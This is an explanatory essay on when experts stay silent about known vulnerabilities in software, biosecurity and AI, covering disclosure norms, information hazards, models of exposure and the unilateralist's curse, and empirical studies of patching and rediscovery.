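# Expert silence about known vulnerabilities and its effects on repairs, policy and public perception of risk

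## What expert silence is and why experts choose it

Expert silence about a vulnerability means that someone who knows of a serious weakness keeps it from the public, or from the people who could act on it. Professions differ sharply over when this is right. Software researchers usually publish a flaw after a deadline. Google Project Zero (2019), a team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' products, gives the maker 90 days and then releases the technical details even if no patch exists. In parts of biosecurity, the field that tries to prevent engineered or accidental outbreaks, newcomers often hear that they should not look for flaws at all. In *Info hazard guidance for biosecurity discussions*, Bakerlee and Alexanian (2024) ask participants in an introductory course not to brainstorm new ways of causing harm with biology. Their request also covers red-teaming, which means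 playing the attacker to find weaknesses.

In *Biosecurity Culture, Computer Security Culture* (2023), the biosecurity researcher Jeff Kaufman (writing as jefftk) attributes most of the difference between the two cultures to what happens once somebody knows about a flaw. A software company can ship a patch, but biology has no vendor, a specific fix can take years, and a general one may not exist. The systems that screen DNA orders for dangerous sequences are one exception. A speaker at a US National Academies workshop described how gene-synthesis companies and Microsoft had red-teamed them. In *Coordinating Vulnerability Disclosure for Biosecurity Sequence Screening Tools*, Alexanian, Beal and Lababidi report that a consortium founded in 2024 now handles flaws in these systems under agreements modelled on cybersecurity practice.

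### The vocabulary

A vulnerability is a weakness in a system, product or safeguard that someone could exploit or that could cause an accident, such as a bug in a phone's operating system, a gap in DNA screening or a design fault in a reactor. A fix is any change that removes the vulnerability or makes it much harder to exploit, such as a software patch or a better screening rule. Expert silence occurs when an expert knows of a vulnerability but does not tell the public, or those who could act, whether by choice or because of a contract, court order or classification. This excludes someone who takes Bakerlee and Alexanian's advice and never looks for vulnerabilities, though the effect on repairs may be much the same.

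Coordinated disclosure means telling the party that can fix a flaw first, and the public after a fix or a set deadline. People in the field disagree about who should set the timetable. The CERT Coordination Center mediates between people who find software flaws and the companies that must repair them. Its *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* reserves the term for timetables that both sides negotiate, and uses "responsible disclosure" where the finder imposes one. The researchers at Google Project Zero used "coordinated" for an arrangement in which the vendor alone decides. They worked that way for over a decade, but switched to deadlines because many fixes took more than six months and some never came. A vendor who decides alone may never choose a date, in which case the finder stays silent and the public never learns of the flaw.

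An embargo is the agreed period during which the parties keep a reported flaw from the public. Leaks can end it early, and Google Project Zero by default does not share its reports with affected third parties, partly because it has seen such sharing raise the risk of leaks and slow patches. Rediscovery, when a second party independently finds the same flaw, ends the protection without a leak. CERT/CC's *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* has an entry for vendors who receive a second report of a flaw already under embargo, but an attacker who found the flaw would not report it. Project Zero's researchers say they cannot know for sure when an attacker already had one of their bugs, but that it happens regularly enough to affect their policy.

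The opposite worry is that speaking does the damage. Philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) supplied the standard vocabulary for this worry, defining an information hazard as the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The hazard may lie in data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, or in an idea alone, since a capable developer who learns that a fission bomb is possible can work out the details. An attention hazard is the risk that showing concern about a danger draws ill-intentioned people to it, even without details. Would-be attackers have a huge number of possible ways to do harm to search through, and defenders who discuss their worst weaknesses in public do part of that search for them. The usual example, which Bakerlee and Alexanian cite, is a 1999 email in which Ayman al-Zawahiri of al-Qaeda wrote that the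 group became aware of biological weapons only because its enemies kept expressing concern about how simple they were to make.

Visible secrecy can backfire in the same way, since an adversary who notices someone trying to hide an idea may infer that it is valuable. Bostrom catalogued these harms but did not try to estimate how common they are or weigh them against the benefits of information. So calling something an information hazard does not by itself justify keeping quiet about it.

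Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2019), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, tried to give some guidance on weighing openness against secrecy in biology. They argued that the right amount of either depends on who might misuse the information and what those people could find out for themselves, so they rejected a single scale running from openness to secrecy. If the only plausible attackers are a few sophisticated states, publishing a dangerous but easily discovered fact does little harm, because those states probably know it already, and it helps defenders. But if the plausible attackers are many and unskilled, publishing the same fact may help most of them take a step they could never have taken alone.

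They also compare a dangerous project to a puzzle. The piece that is hardest to find is the most hazardous to publish, and it may be practical know-how rather than an experimental result. They advise anticipating the hazard before doing the work, asking how much the result would help good and bad actors, and disclosing it in whatever way puts the bad ones at the greatest disadvantage. That can favour openness, because secrecy stops other scientists from checking a claim or developing a countermeasure, and people who do not know about a danger can stumble into it.

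Tiered access is a middle option between publishing everything and publishing nothing. It gives readers different amounts of detail depending on who they are and why they need it. Lewis and colleagues come close to this when they suggest verifying who is accessing particular information. The idea matters for dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether an AI model could give serious help with harm, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. A tester who finds that a model gives such help has found a vulnerability, and has to decide whom to tell and how much.

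### Four sources of silence

Some expert silence results from state classification. The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) allows US officials to classify information about the vulnerabilities of systems, installations or infrastructure if they can describe the damage to national security that could reasonably be expected from its release. The order covers only information that the government owns, controls or had produced, so it doesn't apply to a private researcher's independent findings. Officials must also set a release date, normally within 25 years. More recently, Mullick (2026) reported in *Trump order sets AI security benchmarks* that President Trump had signed an order creating classified benchmarks for testing advanced AI models.

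Legal and contractual restrictions silence some experts who might prefer to speak. According to CERT/CC's *Disclosure Choices*, non-disclosure agreements sometimes enforce complete secrecy about a software flaw, which vendors may want in order to protect trade secrets. Courts can also order silence. Governments can classify information, but they have other legal tools too. Lewis and colleagues recount that the Dutch government tried to apply export controls to research on a modified bird flu virus.

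Experts may choose to stay silent to prevent misuse, even when no law requires it. CERT/CC notes that some finders tell nobody about a flaw, hoping that attackers will not learn of it if no one mentions it. For this to work, everyone who knows about the flaw must stay silent. Bakerlee and Alexanian point out that even if twenty-four people independently think of something dangerous and keep it to themselves, a twenty-fifth can spread it irreversibly.

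Institutional self-interest is the least respectable reason for silence and probably a common one. Bostrom lists an "embarrassment hazard" from disclosure and observes that damage to a firm's reputation can cost it billions of dollars. CERT/CC names the fear of bad press among vendors' reasons for staying quiet. Insiders may also value the secrets themselves. Bostrom quotes an essay by Arthur Kantrowitz on people who build careers inside secret programmes and whose power comes chiefly from access to classified information.

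A single silence can easily have several of these motives. For example, a company might ask a researcher to sign a non-disclosure agreement about an unpatched flaw. The contract binds the researcher, attackers stay uninformed for a while, and the company avoids bad press. The managers who asked for the signature may not know which consideration motivated them.

In a real case from microbiology, outsiders likewise could not tell whether scientists withheld a genetic sequence to protect the public or to keep rivals out. The scientists reported what they believed was a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not neutralise. With the journal's agreement, they withheld its sequence, citing the risk of misuse. This also severely limited how many other groups could work on the toxin. When other laboratories did receive the bacterial strains, their results contradicted the original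 claims about both the sequence and the antitoxins. A commentary that Lewis and colleagues quote warned that it is unethical to impede research competitors for "personal, professional, or commercial motives". That is a hint, but well short of proof, that someone had such a motive.

American law has the same difficulty. An Obama administration order forbade officials to classify anything in order to conceal lawbreaking, inefficiency or administrative error, or to prevent embarrassment. Whether a memo about a weak lock at a government laboratory is properly secret may therefore depend on why an official classified it. The order encourages holders of classified information to challenge its classification, but only if they already have authorised access. Everyone else must rely on the institution's explanation. Bostrom, who takes information hazards more seriously than most, still writes that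 policies restricting information have often served special interests and that outsiders often have reason for scepticism.

### Degrees of disclosure

CERT/CC observes that arguments about disclosing software flaws tend to centre on when to disclose, how much detail to give and whom to tell. The table sets out levels of detail and audience. Timing is a separate choice, since a finder can stay at any level for a week or for decades.

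| Degree | What others learn | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody told | Nothing | A finder keeps a flaw private and hopes that attackers miss it |
| Fixer told | The party able to repair the flaw gets the details | A software company receives a report with a 90-day deadline |
| Government told | Officials or their advisers see the details | A US advisory board considers two unpublished bird flu papers |
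| Existence made public | That there is a flaw, and roughly where | A public list gives the vendor, the product and the deadline |
| Severity made public | How bad the flaw is, without the means to exploit it | Scientists report that antitoxins fail against a toxin and withhold its sequence |
| Method made public | Enough to reproduce the finding | A full technical report appears after the deadline |

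People do not always move down the table in order. In the bird flu case, the virologist Ron Fouchier told a conference in Malta in September 2011 that he had made the H5N1 virus contagious in a laboratory mammal. The US advisory board recommended against publishing the papers only after that talk. The existence and severity of the danger were therefore public while the government was still reviewing the method.

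Publishing only the existence of a flaw is the newest of these practices in software. In July 2025, Willis (2025) announced that Google's Project Zero would name the vendor and product within about a week of reporting a flaw, and its *Reporting Transparency* list was still receiving new entries in November 2026. The team argues that all complex software has flaws, so an attacker learns almost nothing from hearing that one more exists. CERT/CC is more cautious, warning that news of a problem without a remedy can give adversaries the advantage until the remedy arrives. Project Zero's argument seems right for a phone's media player, but it applies poorly to fields where the existence of the weakness is itself the discovery, as it was with the fission bomb.

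### Two questions and a skewed sample

Whether an expert's silence delayed a fix does not determine whether it prevented harm. Silence may slow a repair by years yet keep attackers away throughout, or it may leave the repair schedule unchanged and protect nobody because attackers already knew about the flaw. Judging either effect also requires comparing what happened with what would have happened if the expert had spoken up.

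The known cases of expert silence are a skewed sample. Silence that fails tends to come out through an accident or an inquiry, while silence that works leaves little public trace, because no attack or explosion follows and the people who knew move on to other jobs. CERT/CC says that outcome data are hard to find for flaws that finders disclose to no one, because those flaws are by definition hidden. Lewis and colleagues mention stories of researchers who threw out their virus stocks after a surprising and possibly dangerous result. If the stories are true, some of those researchers may have prevented a disaster and others may have destroyed something harmless, but nobody can count how many did either.

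A hypothetical example shows how strong the distortion can be. Suppose experts keep quiet about 1,000 vulnerabilities, and 900 of these silences end well while 100 end in disaster. If the public eventually hears about 2% of the good endings and 80% of the bad ones, it will know of 18 successes and 80 failures. Anyone working from the known cases would conclude that silence fails about four times in five, when the true figure is one in ten. The distortion can also run the other way, because a silence looks successful when an attacker uses the secret flaw and is never caught. Declassification corrects the record a little, but only decades later.

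The skew is weakest where every flaw eventually becomes public, which is the main strength of software statistics. By July 2025, Google Project Zero had set deadlines on 2,131 vulnerabilities and had published only 95 of them without a patch, so vendors met the deadline in 95.5% of cases. Even these figures need careful interpretation, because there is no comparable set of bugs that the team reported without a deadline. The team also acknowledges that some vendors prioritize its reports over other people's, so part of the gain in speed may have come from delaying other repairs.

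Other kinds of evidence have different limits. Formal models can identify the conditions under which silence reduces harm, but not whether those conditions hold. The flaws that AI systems found in 2026 put new strain on the usual repair arrangements, but they are too recent for anyone to know how most of the silences will end. Case histories from nuclear and biological security can show who knew what and when, sometimes in individual memos, but they suffer most from the skew. Practitioners can describe silences that never reached the public record, but they have reputations to protect and sometimes secrecy agreements to honour. Experiments on public reaction can isolate the effect of hearing about a danger, or of learning that officials hid one, because researchers decide at random who hears what. They usually measure how people respond to a short written scenario, which may differ from how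 a city responds to real news.

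## Models of when silence reduces harm

An expert who finds a flaw before attackers do can publish it or keep quiet. Silence makes the flaw harder for attackers to find, but it may also reduce the pressure on whoever should fix it. A small model shows how these two effects trade off.

### The exposure model

If attackers find the flaw at a steady rate of r per month and the fix takes T months, the chance that they find it before the fix is 1 − e^(−rT), which is close to rT when rT is small. At a rate of 1% a month over three months, the chance is almost 3%. T should include the time users take to install the fix, because they remain vulnerable until then.

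The table uses invented rates and times.

| Choice | Attackers' rate | Time to fix | Chance attackers find it first | Average time they hold it before the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 1% a month | 24 months | 21% | 81 days |
| Publication | 20% a month | 1 month | 18% | 3 days |
| Silence about an obscure flaw | 0.5% a month | 24 months | 11% | 42 days |
| Private report to the vendor | 1.5% a month | 3 months | 4% | 2 days |

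If the silent rate is 1% a month, publication makes attackers 20 times faster but brings the fix 24 times sooner, so it does slightly less harm than silence. If the silent rate is only 0.5%, publication makes attackers 40 times faster and still brings the fix 24 times sooner, so silence does less harm. The break-even point is a silent rate of about 0.83% a month.

The last column averages over every case, including the many in which attackers never find the flaw. By this measure, publication does better than silence even for the obscure flaw, because attackers who find a secret flaw early may have a year or more to use it. The relevant column depends on the type of harm. A spy who reads messages through a flaw does more damage with each week of access, but someone who releases a pathogen may need only one chance.

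The case for silence is strongest when no fix exists, because publication can't speed up a repair. At the rates above, attackers would have a 91% chance of finding a published flaw within a year, against 11% for a secret one. At 1% a month, though, the chance that they have found the secret flaw reaches 70% after ten years. Silence therefore delays discovery, which helps a lot if someone will retire the flawed system in the meantime and not much otherwise.

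Publication can help even without a fix if it prompts people to protect themselves in other ways. Suppose the fix takes 24 months whether or not the flaw is published, but users who hear about the flaw can switch off the affected feature. Attackers have a 99% chance of learning of a published flaw in that time. If switching off the feature prevents 90% of the damage, the expected loss is about 10% of the loss from a full attack, compared with 21% under silence. For publication to do no worse than silence, the precaution has to prevent at least 78% of the damage.

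The harm from an attack may also depend on whether the flaw was published. For the obscure flaw, the chance of an attack is about 11% under silence and 18% under publication. If victims of a secret flaw don't know what to look for and suffer twice the damage, the expected loss from silence doubles to about 23% of the damage from an ordinary attack, and publication becomes the better choice. Publication could instead increase the harm, since it may arm hundreds of attackers where silence would have left one.

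Some empirical evidence supports the assumption that publication speeds attackers up. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compares attacks on software flaws disclosed in full with attacks on flaws disclosed in a limited way. Full disclosure made attacks spread faster and further, and raised the risk of a first attack.

### Why vendors need deadlines

The private report has the lowest chance of discovery in the table, but only because the hypothetical vendor finishes the patch in three months. A real vendor may have little reason to hurry. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models a social planner who sets how long the vendor has before a flaw becomes public, and a vendor who decides when to release the patch. The vendor pays for the patch, but its customers suffer most of the losses from attacks, so it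 tends to patch later than would be best for society as a whole. The planner can get it to patch sooner by shortening the time before disclosure.

Suppose, in an invented example much simpler than their model, that a patch costs $100,000 divided by the number of months the vendor takes, because rushed work is expensive. While the flaw is secret, attacks cost $4,000 a month, of which the vendor bears a quarter. The total cost is lowest, at $40,000, if the vendor takes five months. But the vendor counts only its own share of the losses, so it prefers to take ten months, which raises the total to $50,000.

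Suppose publication raises the losses to $40,000 a month, of which the vendor again bears a quarter. With a five-month deadline, taking a sixth month would save the vendor about $3,300 but add $10,000 to its losses, so it patches on time. With a two-month deadline, finishing on time would cost the vendor more than a few weeks of public attacks would, so it misses the deadline and patches after about 3.2 months. The total cost is then roughly $86,000, more than with no deadline.

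Arora, Telang and Xu also considered users who can protect themselves with a temporary workaround. Such workarounds give the planner more leverage and favour a shorter deadline, though users without one may end up worse off.

*Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* also models users' decisions. In its game, releasing an update reveals the flaw to a hacker, and users install the update only if the protection is worth the trouble. Disclosure can be the best policy in this game only when the hacker can search with little effort for flaws that the vendor doesn't know about. This fits the exposure model, because easy searching leads to a high rate of discovery even under silence.

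### When disclosure helps defenders more

*A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (Swire, 2004) sorts cases by how much disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. Swire tried to work out when programmers are right that "there is no security through obscurity" and when the Second World War slogan "loose lips sink ships" is right. In the model, disclosure mostly helps defenders in open-source software and mostly helps attackers in military defence. It may also help both sides a great deal, as when the FBI and CIA exchange information, or make little difference to either because the facts are already public.

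Whether silence reduces harm depends largely on whether attackers get more than one try. Swire's (2001) early draft, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, uses the example of a pit covered with leaves. The pit may well catch the first trespasser, but everyone who hears about it then walks around it. A defender can restore the surprise by digging new pits between attacks. Mass-market software is more like a pit that never moves, because hackers can probe their own copies as often as they like and tell each other what they find. Secrecy about the software's design is therefore weak protection, although it still makes sense to keep a password secret.

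Swire's account also explains why the audience matters. An army can identify its own defenders and order them to act, so it can repair a weakness without telling the enemy. A company whose software runs on millions of strangers' computers cannot reach them all privately or order them to install a fix. Shostack (2004), in *Swire on Disclosure*, praised the paper but called the model "semi-mathematical" because it ranks effects as high or low without assigning numbers.

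*Is this Paper Dangerous?* (Shapiro and Siegel, 2010) applies game theory to governments that hold information useful to terrorists. In its first model, both sides search for weak points in systems such as power grids, and releasing general data speeds up both searches. The longer the terrorists look for a better target, the more weak points the government has time to defend. If the government's side finds and fixes weaknesses much faster, openness pushes terrorists towards early attacks on less valuable targets. If the terrorists are much better at searching, any release does harm, though Shapiro and Siegel consider this case highly unlikely.

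Their second model covers weaknesses that the government already knows about. Disclosing one makes terrorists more likely to learn of the target but may make an attack less likely to succeed. They would keep quiet if airport swabs routinely missed a class of explosives, since an outsider would struggle to discover that. They see less danger in discussing the chemical trains that ran within blocks of the US Capitol, because anyone could see them. Disclosing information about one site can also send attackers to another, so a government has to consider its targets together.

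Telling only the people who can act avoids some of this risk, but officials must know whom to tell. The managers of a US border fingerprint system had never thought of one way to evade it, so they never consulted the right experts. Two outside researchers used performance data on a government website to find the weakness and a remedy. Even telling the right people may not be enough. According to Shapiro and Siegel, the power industry began to take stockpiling spare transformers seriously only after many articles had drawn attention to the shortage.

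These results assume a government that wants what is best for society. Shapiro and Siegel acknowledge that an official may fear blame for releasing information about a site that terrorists later attack, even when releasing it lowers the overall risk. Real governments are therefore probably more secretive than is optimal in the model.

### Why software may be a poor guide to AI and biology

In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, a program that generates text, and called its staged release an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from software security. Critics also borrowed from that field. Two master's students at Brown University published a replica to show that a malicious group could easily build one. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) questions whether lessons from software apply to AI research at all.

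Like Lewis and colleagues, Shevlane and Dafoe ask what attackers could find out for themselves. Publication most helps attackers in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. Who is in this zone depends on what researchers release. A scientific insight may help a sophisticated group that was close to finding it, while working code helps people with much less skill. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that researchers should not justify publishing a result by saying that another team soon will. Each researcher should instead ask what the whole field should decide.

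Disclosure helps defenders only if a good fix exists and they can spread it, an advantage Kaufman saw in software over biology. Shevlane and Dafoe add that attackers are fairly likely to find software flaws unaided. Defence is much harder in their other examples. In 2003 a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to give up master-key systems, one building at a time. Some viruses, such as HIV, have no vaccine. A centrifuge design helps a country make a nuclear weapon but does not help it build better bunkers.

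Shevlane and Dafoe expect AI misuse to be hard to fix because it often exploits ordinary social habits. Criminals who used synthetic speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, for example, exploited people's trust in a familiar voice. Software that detects fakes may help, but attackers can train their systems to evade it, and screening calls might require surveillance. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication would harm security more than help it in a significant fraction of AI cases. They leave out the other benefits of open research, which could still justify publication.

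Shevlane and Dafoe's argument is about AI research that people could misuse, and it applies unevenly to flaws in a particular AI system. A company that runs a model on its own servers can change it for everyone at once, which is the easy case by their criteria. The company cannot change copies that other people have already downloaded.

### When many people can publish, or veto

The models described so far have a single decision-maker, but often several people know about a flaw and any of them can publish it. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) showed that such a group will publish too often even if every member wants only the common good. The paper compares this "unilateralist's curse" to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be someone who has overestimated what the item is worth.

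In one model, publication has a true value V, which is negative if it would do more harm than good. Each of N people estimates V with an independent random error and publishes if the estimate is above zero. Let F(x) be the probability that an error is below x. When V is negative, each person correctly holds back with probability F(−V). All N hold back with probability F(−V)^N, so at least one publishes with probability 1 − F(−V)^N.

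Suppose V is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. One person acting alone would publish by mistake 16% of the time. The chance that somebody publishes rises to about 50% with four people, 82% with ten and 97% with twenty, because the most optimistic person in effect decides for everyone.

The opposite problem arises when any one person can block a useful warning. Suppose a warning has a value of +1 and ten officials, whose judgements have the same random errors, must all approve it. Each has a 16% chance of wrongly refusing, so there is an 82% chance that at least one blocks it. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. An institution can easily have both problems. If any of a hundred employees can leak the dangerous details but a careful public warning needs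 ten signatures, the details may well get out without the warning.

Bostrom and colleagues recommend that people in these situations become less willing to publish, or to veto, on their own judgement. In a version of their model where the true value of publishing, V, varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1, each of two people should publish only if their estimate is above 0.54. With four people, the threshold rises to 1. A majority vote also works well, cutting the chance of mistaken publication from 58% to 3% for five people when V is −1. But voters have to discuss the flaw, and some may not know that the others exist. In that case, each can still ask whether a majority would favour publishing, and act on the answer.

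Whistleblowing is the obvious objection to deferring to the group. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, though most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against it. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may selectively remember the unilateral acts that turned out well, and that a fair vote might include outsiders. They also accept that the unilateralist's curse could have been useful in societies that were otherwise too deferential. This matters for expert silence because an organisation that punishes people who speak out may already publish too little.

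The numbers also depend on the errors being independent. Ten officials who all rely on the same mistaken briefing will tend to make the same mistake, so they behave more like one official than ten. This weakens the curse, but it also means a vote among them would correct very little.

### The missing numbers

To use the exposure model, an expert needs the attackers' rate of discovery and the repair time under both silence and publication, even though only one of the two will happen. The rate under silence is the hardest to estimate because attackers seldom announce what they have found. In the invented example, the decision depends on this rate, since silence has the lower chance of discovery at 0.5% a month but publication does at 1%. If experts kept 100 similar flaws secret for two years, attackers would find about 11 at the lower rate and 21 at the higher one, so the outcome for a single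 flaw would give little evidence of which rate is correct.

The published models have similar gaps. In reply to Shostack, Swire agreed that it is often hard to estimate how much attackers learn from each attack. Shapiro and Siegel wrote of their own trade-offs that "none are simple to quantify and some are inherently unknowable". The size of the harm is no easier to estimate, particularly for a kind of attack that has never happened. For a single flaw, an expert who favours silence can assume 0.5% a month, one who favours publication can assume 1%, and neither can prove the other wrong.

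## Studies of software repair, rediscovery and attack

Researchers can roughly quantify silence about software flaws because vendors and coordinators often record when they learned of a flaw, when the public learned of it and when the patch was released. Most of these records are old and all are incomplete, but they are directly relevant to the quantities whose values were invented for the exposure model.

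### Publication and the speed of patches

*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2006) provides the best-known estimate of how vendors react to disclosure. The study combines records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a website that also published flaws. Disclosure made vendors 137% more likely to patch, and instant disclosure brought the patch almost 29 days sooner.

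The 137% is an increase in the speed of patching, and is a poor measure of how many flaws ever get fixed. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live, estimates the chance that a patch arrives on a given day if it hasn't arrived already. It can also include flaws that still had no patch when the study ended, which a simple average would have to leave out. Suppose a secret flaw has a 0.5% chance of being patched each day. A 137% increase would give a disclosed flaw a chance of about 1.2%. Half of the secret flaws would have a patch after 138 days, and half of the disclosed ones after 58. After a year, 84% of the secret flaws and 99% of the disclosed ones would have a patch, a much smaller difference than 137%.

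In the journal version, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) restated this result as a nearly two-and-a-half-fold increase in the daily chance of a patch. They also found consistent results in a second public data set. The 29-day figure comes from the 2006 version and applies to instant disclosure, so it doesn't show what a 45-day or 90-day deadline would achieve.

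Both versions also found that vendors responded faster to flaws that came through CERT/CC. The 2006 version suggests that CERT/CC had better lines of communication with vendors and that vendors valued its analysis. If so, a good private channel also speeds repairs, and some of the apparent effect of publicity may depend on who tells the vendor about the flaw.

A bigger difficulty is that nobody assigns flaws to secrecy or publicity at random. Finders may take the most dangerous flaws to the vendor privately, and the vendor may rush to fix those anyway, which would make publicity look less effective than it is. Finders may also publish because a vendor has ignored them, which would have the same effect. If finders tend to publish flaws that are easy to repair, publicity would look more effective than it is.

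The group shared its data, which the software researcher Derek Jones reanalysed in a Shape of Code blog post, *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016). In the raw data for 2001 to 2003, vendors took longer to patch publicly disclosed flaws than privately reported ones. Jones suspected this was because the severe flaws were reported privately. After adjusting for severity, year and type of vendor, Jones concluded that private disclosure increased the time to a patch by 35% on average, and by 63% in a later model.

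Jones seems to have read the model backwards, however. In this kind of model, a positive coefficient means patches arrive faster. Severe flaws and open-source products have positive coefficients in the same output, and Arora's group had found that vendors patched both faster. On the usual reading, the 35% means private reports led to patches at a 35% higher rate. The effect also varies by year. For a flaw of average severity, Jones's coefficients imply that private reports produced patches at about 2.8 times the rate of public ones in 2001, 1.4 times in 2002 and 0.7 times in 2003. Only the 2003 figure agrees with the original study.

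Jones called the quality of the model "very poor", so it is weak evidence against the original finding, which its authors had checked on other data. It does show that the estimate can change a lot with the choice of model. Publication probably made vendors patch faster in the early 2000s, but the 137% estimate is too unstable to apply to other products or decades.

### Attacks after publication

Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, measured the other side of the trade-off using honeypots, decoy computers with no legitimate users, which makes attacks easy to recognise. They compared the traffic to 14 honeypots, in nine periods of about a week between November 2002 and December 2003, with the known signatures of attacks on 328 randomly chosen flaws. Some of the flaws became public during the study, so they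 could compare attacks on the same flaw before and after publication.

Attackers targeted only 44 of the 328 flaws. The honeypots recorded 153 cases of attack, counting each flaw once per period. In 37 of these cases, nobody had yet published the flaw, so silence had not kept it from attackers.

The simplest comparison in the study suggests that publication adds 0.74 attacks per computer per day, but the calculation appears to contain a sign error. Average attacks on published flaws fell from 2.24 a day to 0.28 between two periods in January 2003, but the results table lists this as a rise of 1.96. Correcting the sign reduces the estimated effect of publication to about a third and nearly eliminates the estimated 0.48 attacks a day that patching a published flaw prevents.

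In a separate regression that follows each flaw over time, the estimated increase from publication is 0.11 attacks a day. This estimate seems better, but it is still rough because so few flaws were attacked. Honeypots also miss attacks aimed at a particular organisation, and Arora and colleagues had no data on the damage attacks caused.

The researchers also found that patches reveal information about flaws. When a flaw became public together with its patch, the first attack came after 16 days on average, compared with 40 days when there was no patch. Attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what the vendor changed. A vendor who silently repairs a secret flaw therefore still shows skilled attackers where to look, while ordinary users may see no reason to install the patch quickly.

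Publishing a vulnerability may affect when attacks happen more than how many there are. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* found that full disclosure sped up attacks but did not change their total volume. The effect was greater in periods when many other flaws were disclosed, possibly because attackers take advantage of overstretched defenders. Earlier attacks can still do more harm, because fewer users have installed the patch by then.

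### From the patch to the user's computer

The exposure model counts the time until users install the fix, which can easily be longer than the time the vendor takes to write it. *The Attack of the Clones*, by Nappa, Johnson and colleagues, followed 1,593 flaws in ten popular Windows programs, using five years of data from 8.4 million computers whose owners shared it with the security company Symantec. Vendors were prompt, with patching beginning within a week before or after disclosure for 77% of the flaws.

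Users were much slower. The table gives the median number of days until half of the vulnerable computers had the patch, excluding flaws for which fewer than half were ever patched.

| Program | All users | Software developers | Security analysts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox | 36 | 23 | 13 |
| Adobe Reader | 188 | 68 | 27 |
| Adobe Flash Player | 247 | 114 | 51 |
| Average of all ten programs | 45 | 24 | 18 |

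Nappa and colleagues identified the groups by the software on each machine. They found only 369 security analysts, so the last column is less certain than the others. Automatic updates cut the average from 41 days to 27.

Patches took longest to reach the last few computers. Chrome updated itself and was the fastest of the ten programs, but its patches still took 246 days to reach 90% of vulnerable machines and 447 days to reach 95%. Earlier researchers reported that 97% of active Chrome browsers moved to a new version within three weeks. The main difference is that Nappa and colleagues included copies that people had installed but rarely opened, some of which an attacker could still exploit.

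They also looked at 54 flaws for which they could date the first known attack code. When that code appeared, the median share of vulnerable computers with the patch was at most 14%. The rest were open to attack, though antivirus software or other defences may have stopped many attacks from succeeding. Still, releasing a patch 29 days sooner looks like a modest gain when it took 188 days for half of Adobe Reader's users to install one. A finder who publishes the full method on the day of the patch also exposes everyone who hasn't yet installed it.

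### How often someone else finds the same flaw

The result of the previous section's hypothetical example depended on whether attackers find a secret flaw at a rate of 0.5% or 1% a month. In 2017, two groups published estimates of rediscovery that fall on either side of the break-even point.

Ablon and Bogart's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* is a study of zero-day flaws, which are flaws the vendor doesn't yet know about. They wrote it for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, and had rare access to 207 such flaws, collected between 2002 and 2016 by a private research group that served as a proxy for a nation-state. According to Federal Times' *New study on software vulnerabilities could be resource for policymakers* (2017), 40% were still unknown to the public, and the median time to build a working attack was 22 days. The flaws stayed undisclosed for 6.9 years on average,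 and outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of them each year.

Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, used public and company records to study 2,679 serious flaws in Chrome, Firefox, Android and the encryption library OpenSSL. They found that 12.7% overall had been reported to the developers by at least two independent parties.

The table converts each estimate into the exposure model's terms, assuming a steady yearly rate. It leaves out OpenSSL, where only 2 of 57 flaws had a recorded duplicate.

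| Flaws | Found again within a year | Rate per month | Chance over two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's private collection | 5.7% | 0.5% | 11% |
| Chrome | 10.8% | 1.0% | 20% |
| Firefox | 14.0% | 1.3% | 26% |
| Android | 21.9% | 2.1% | 39% |

With the invented repair times used earlier, silence does less harm than publication when the rediscovery rate is below about 0.83% a month. Only RAND's rate is that low, so publication would do less harm at the other three rates.

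Much of the gap comes from the kind of flaw each group studied. RAND's collection held flaws that someone had picked for use in operations, which are probably harder to find than the average entry in a bug database. Severity may also matter. Bugcrowd, a company that runs programmes rewarding people who find flaws, told Herr and colleagues that 16.9% of its most severe flaws were found more than once, compared with 28.1% in the next most severe category.

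The two groups also counted different events as rediscoveries. RAND counted a flaw in the private collection becoming public, and Herr's group counted two reports of the same flaw to its developer. Neither method can detect an attacker who finds a flaw and tells nobody. Herr's group also had to stop counting once a flaw became public, because people have little reason to report it after that. More than 60% of the rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the first report, so the steady monthly rates in the table are a simplification.

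Record-keeping errors can also lower or raise estimates of rediscovery. Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, went unnoticed for years before two groups found it within days of each other in 2014, yet OpenSSL's records credit only one of them. In July 2017, Herr and colleagues overestimated rediscovery at 15% to 20% a year. They published the lower figure in October, after finding that many of Chrome's apparent duplicates came from Google's automatic testing system or from one person reporting twice.

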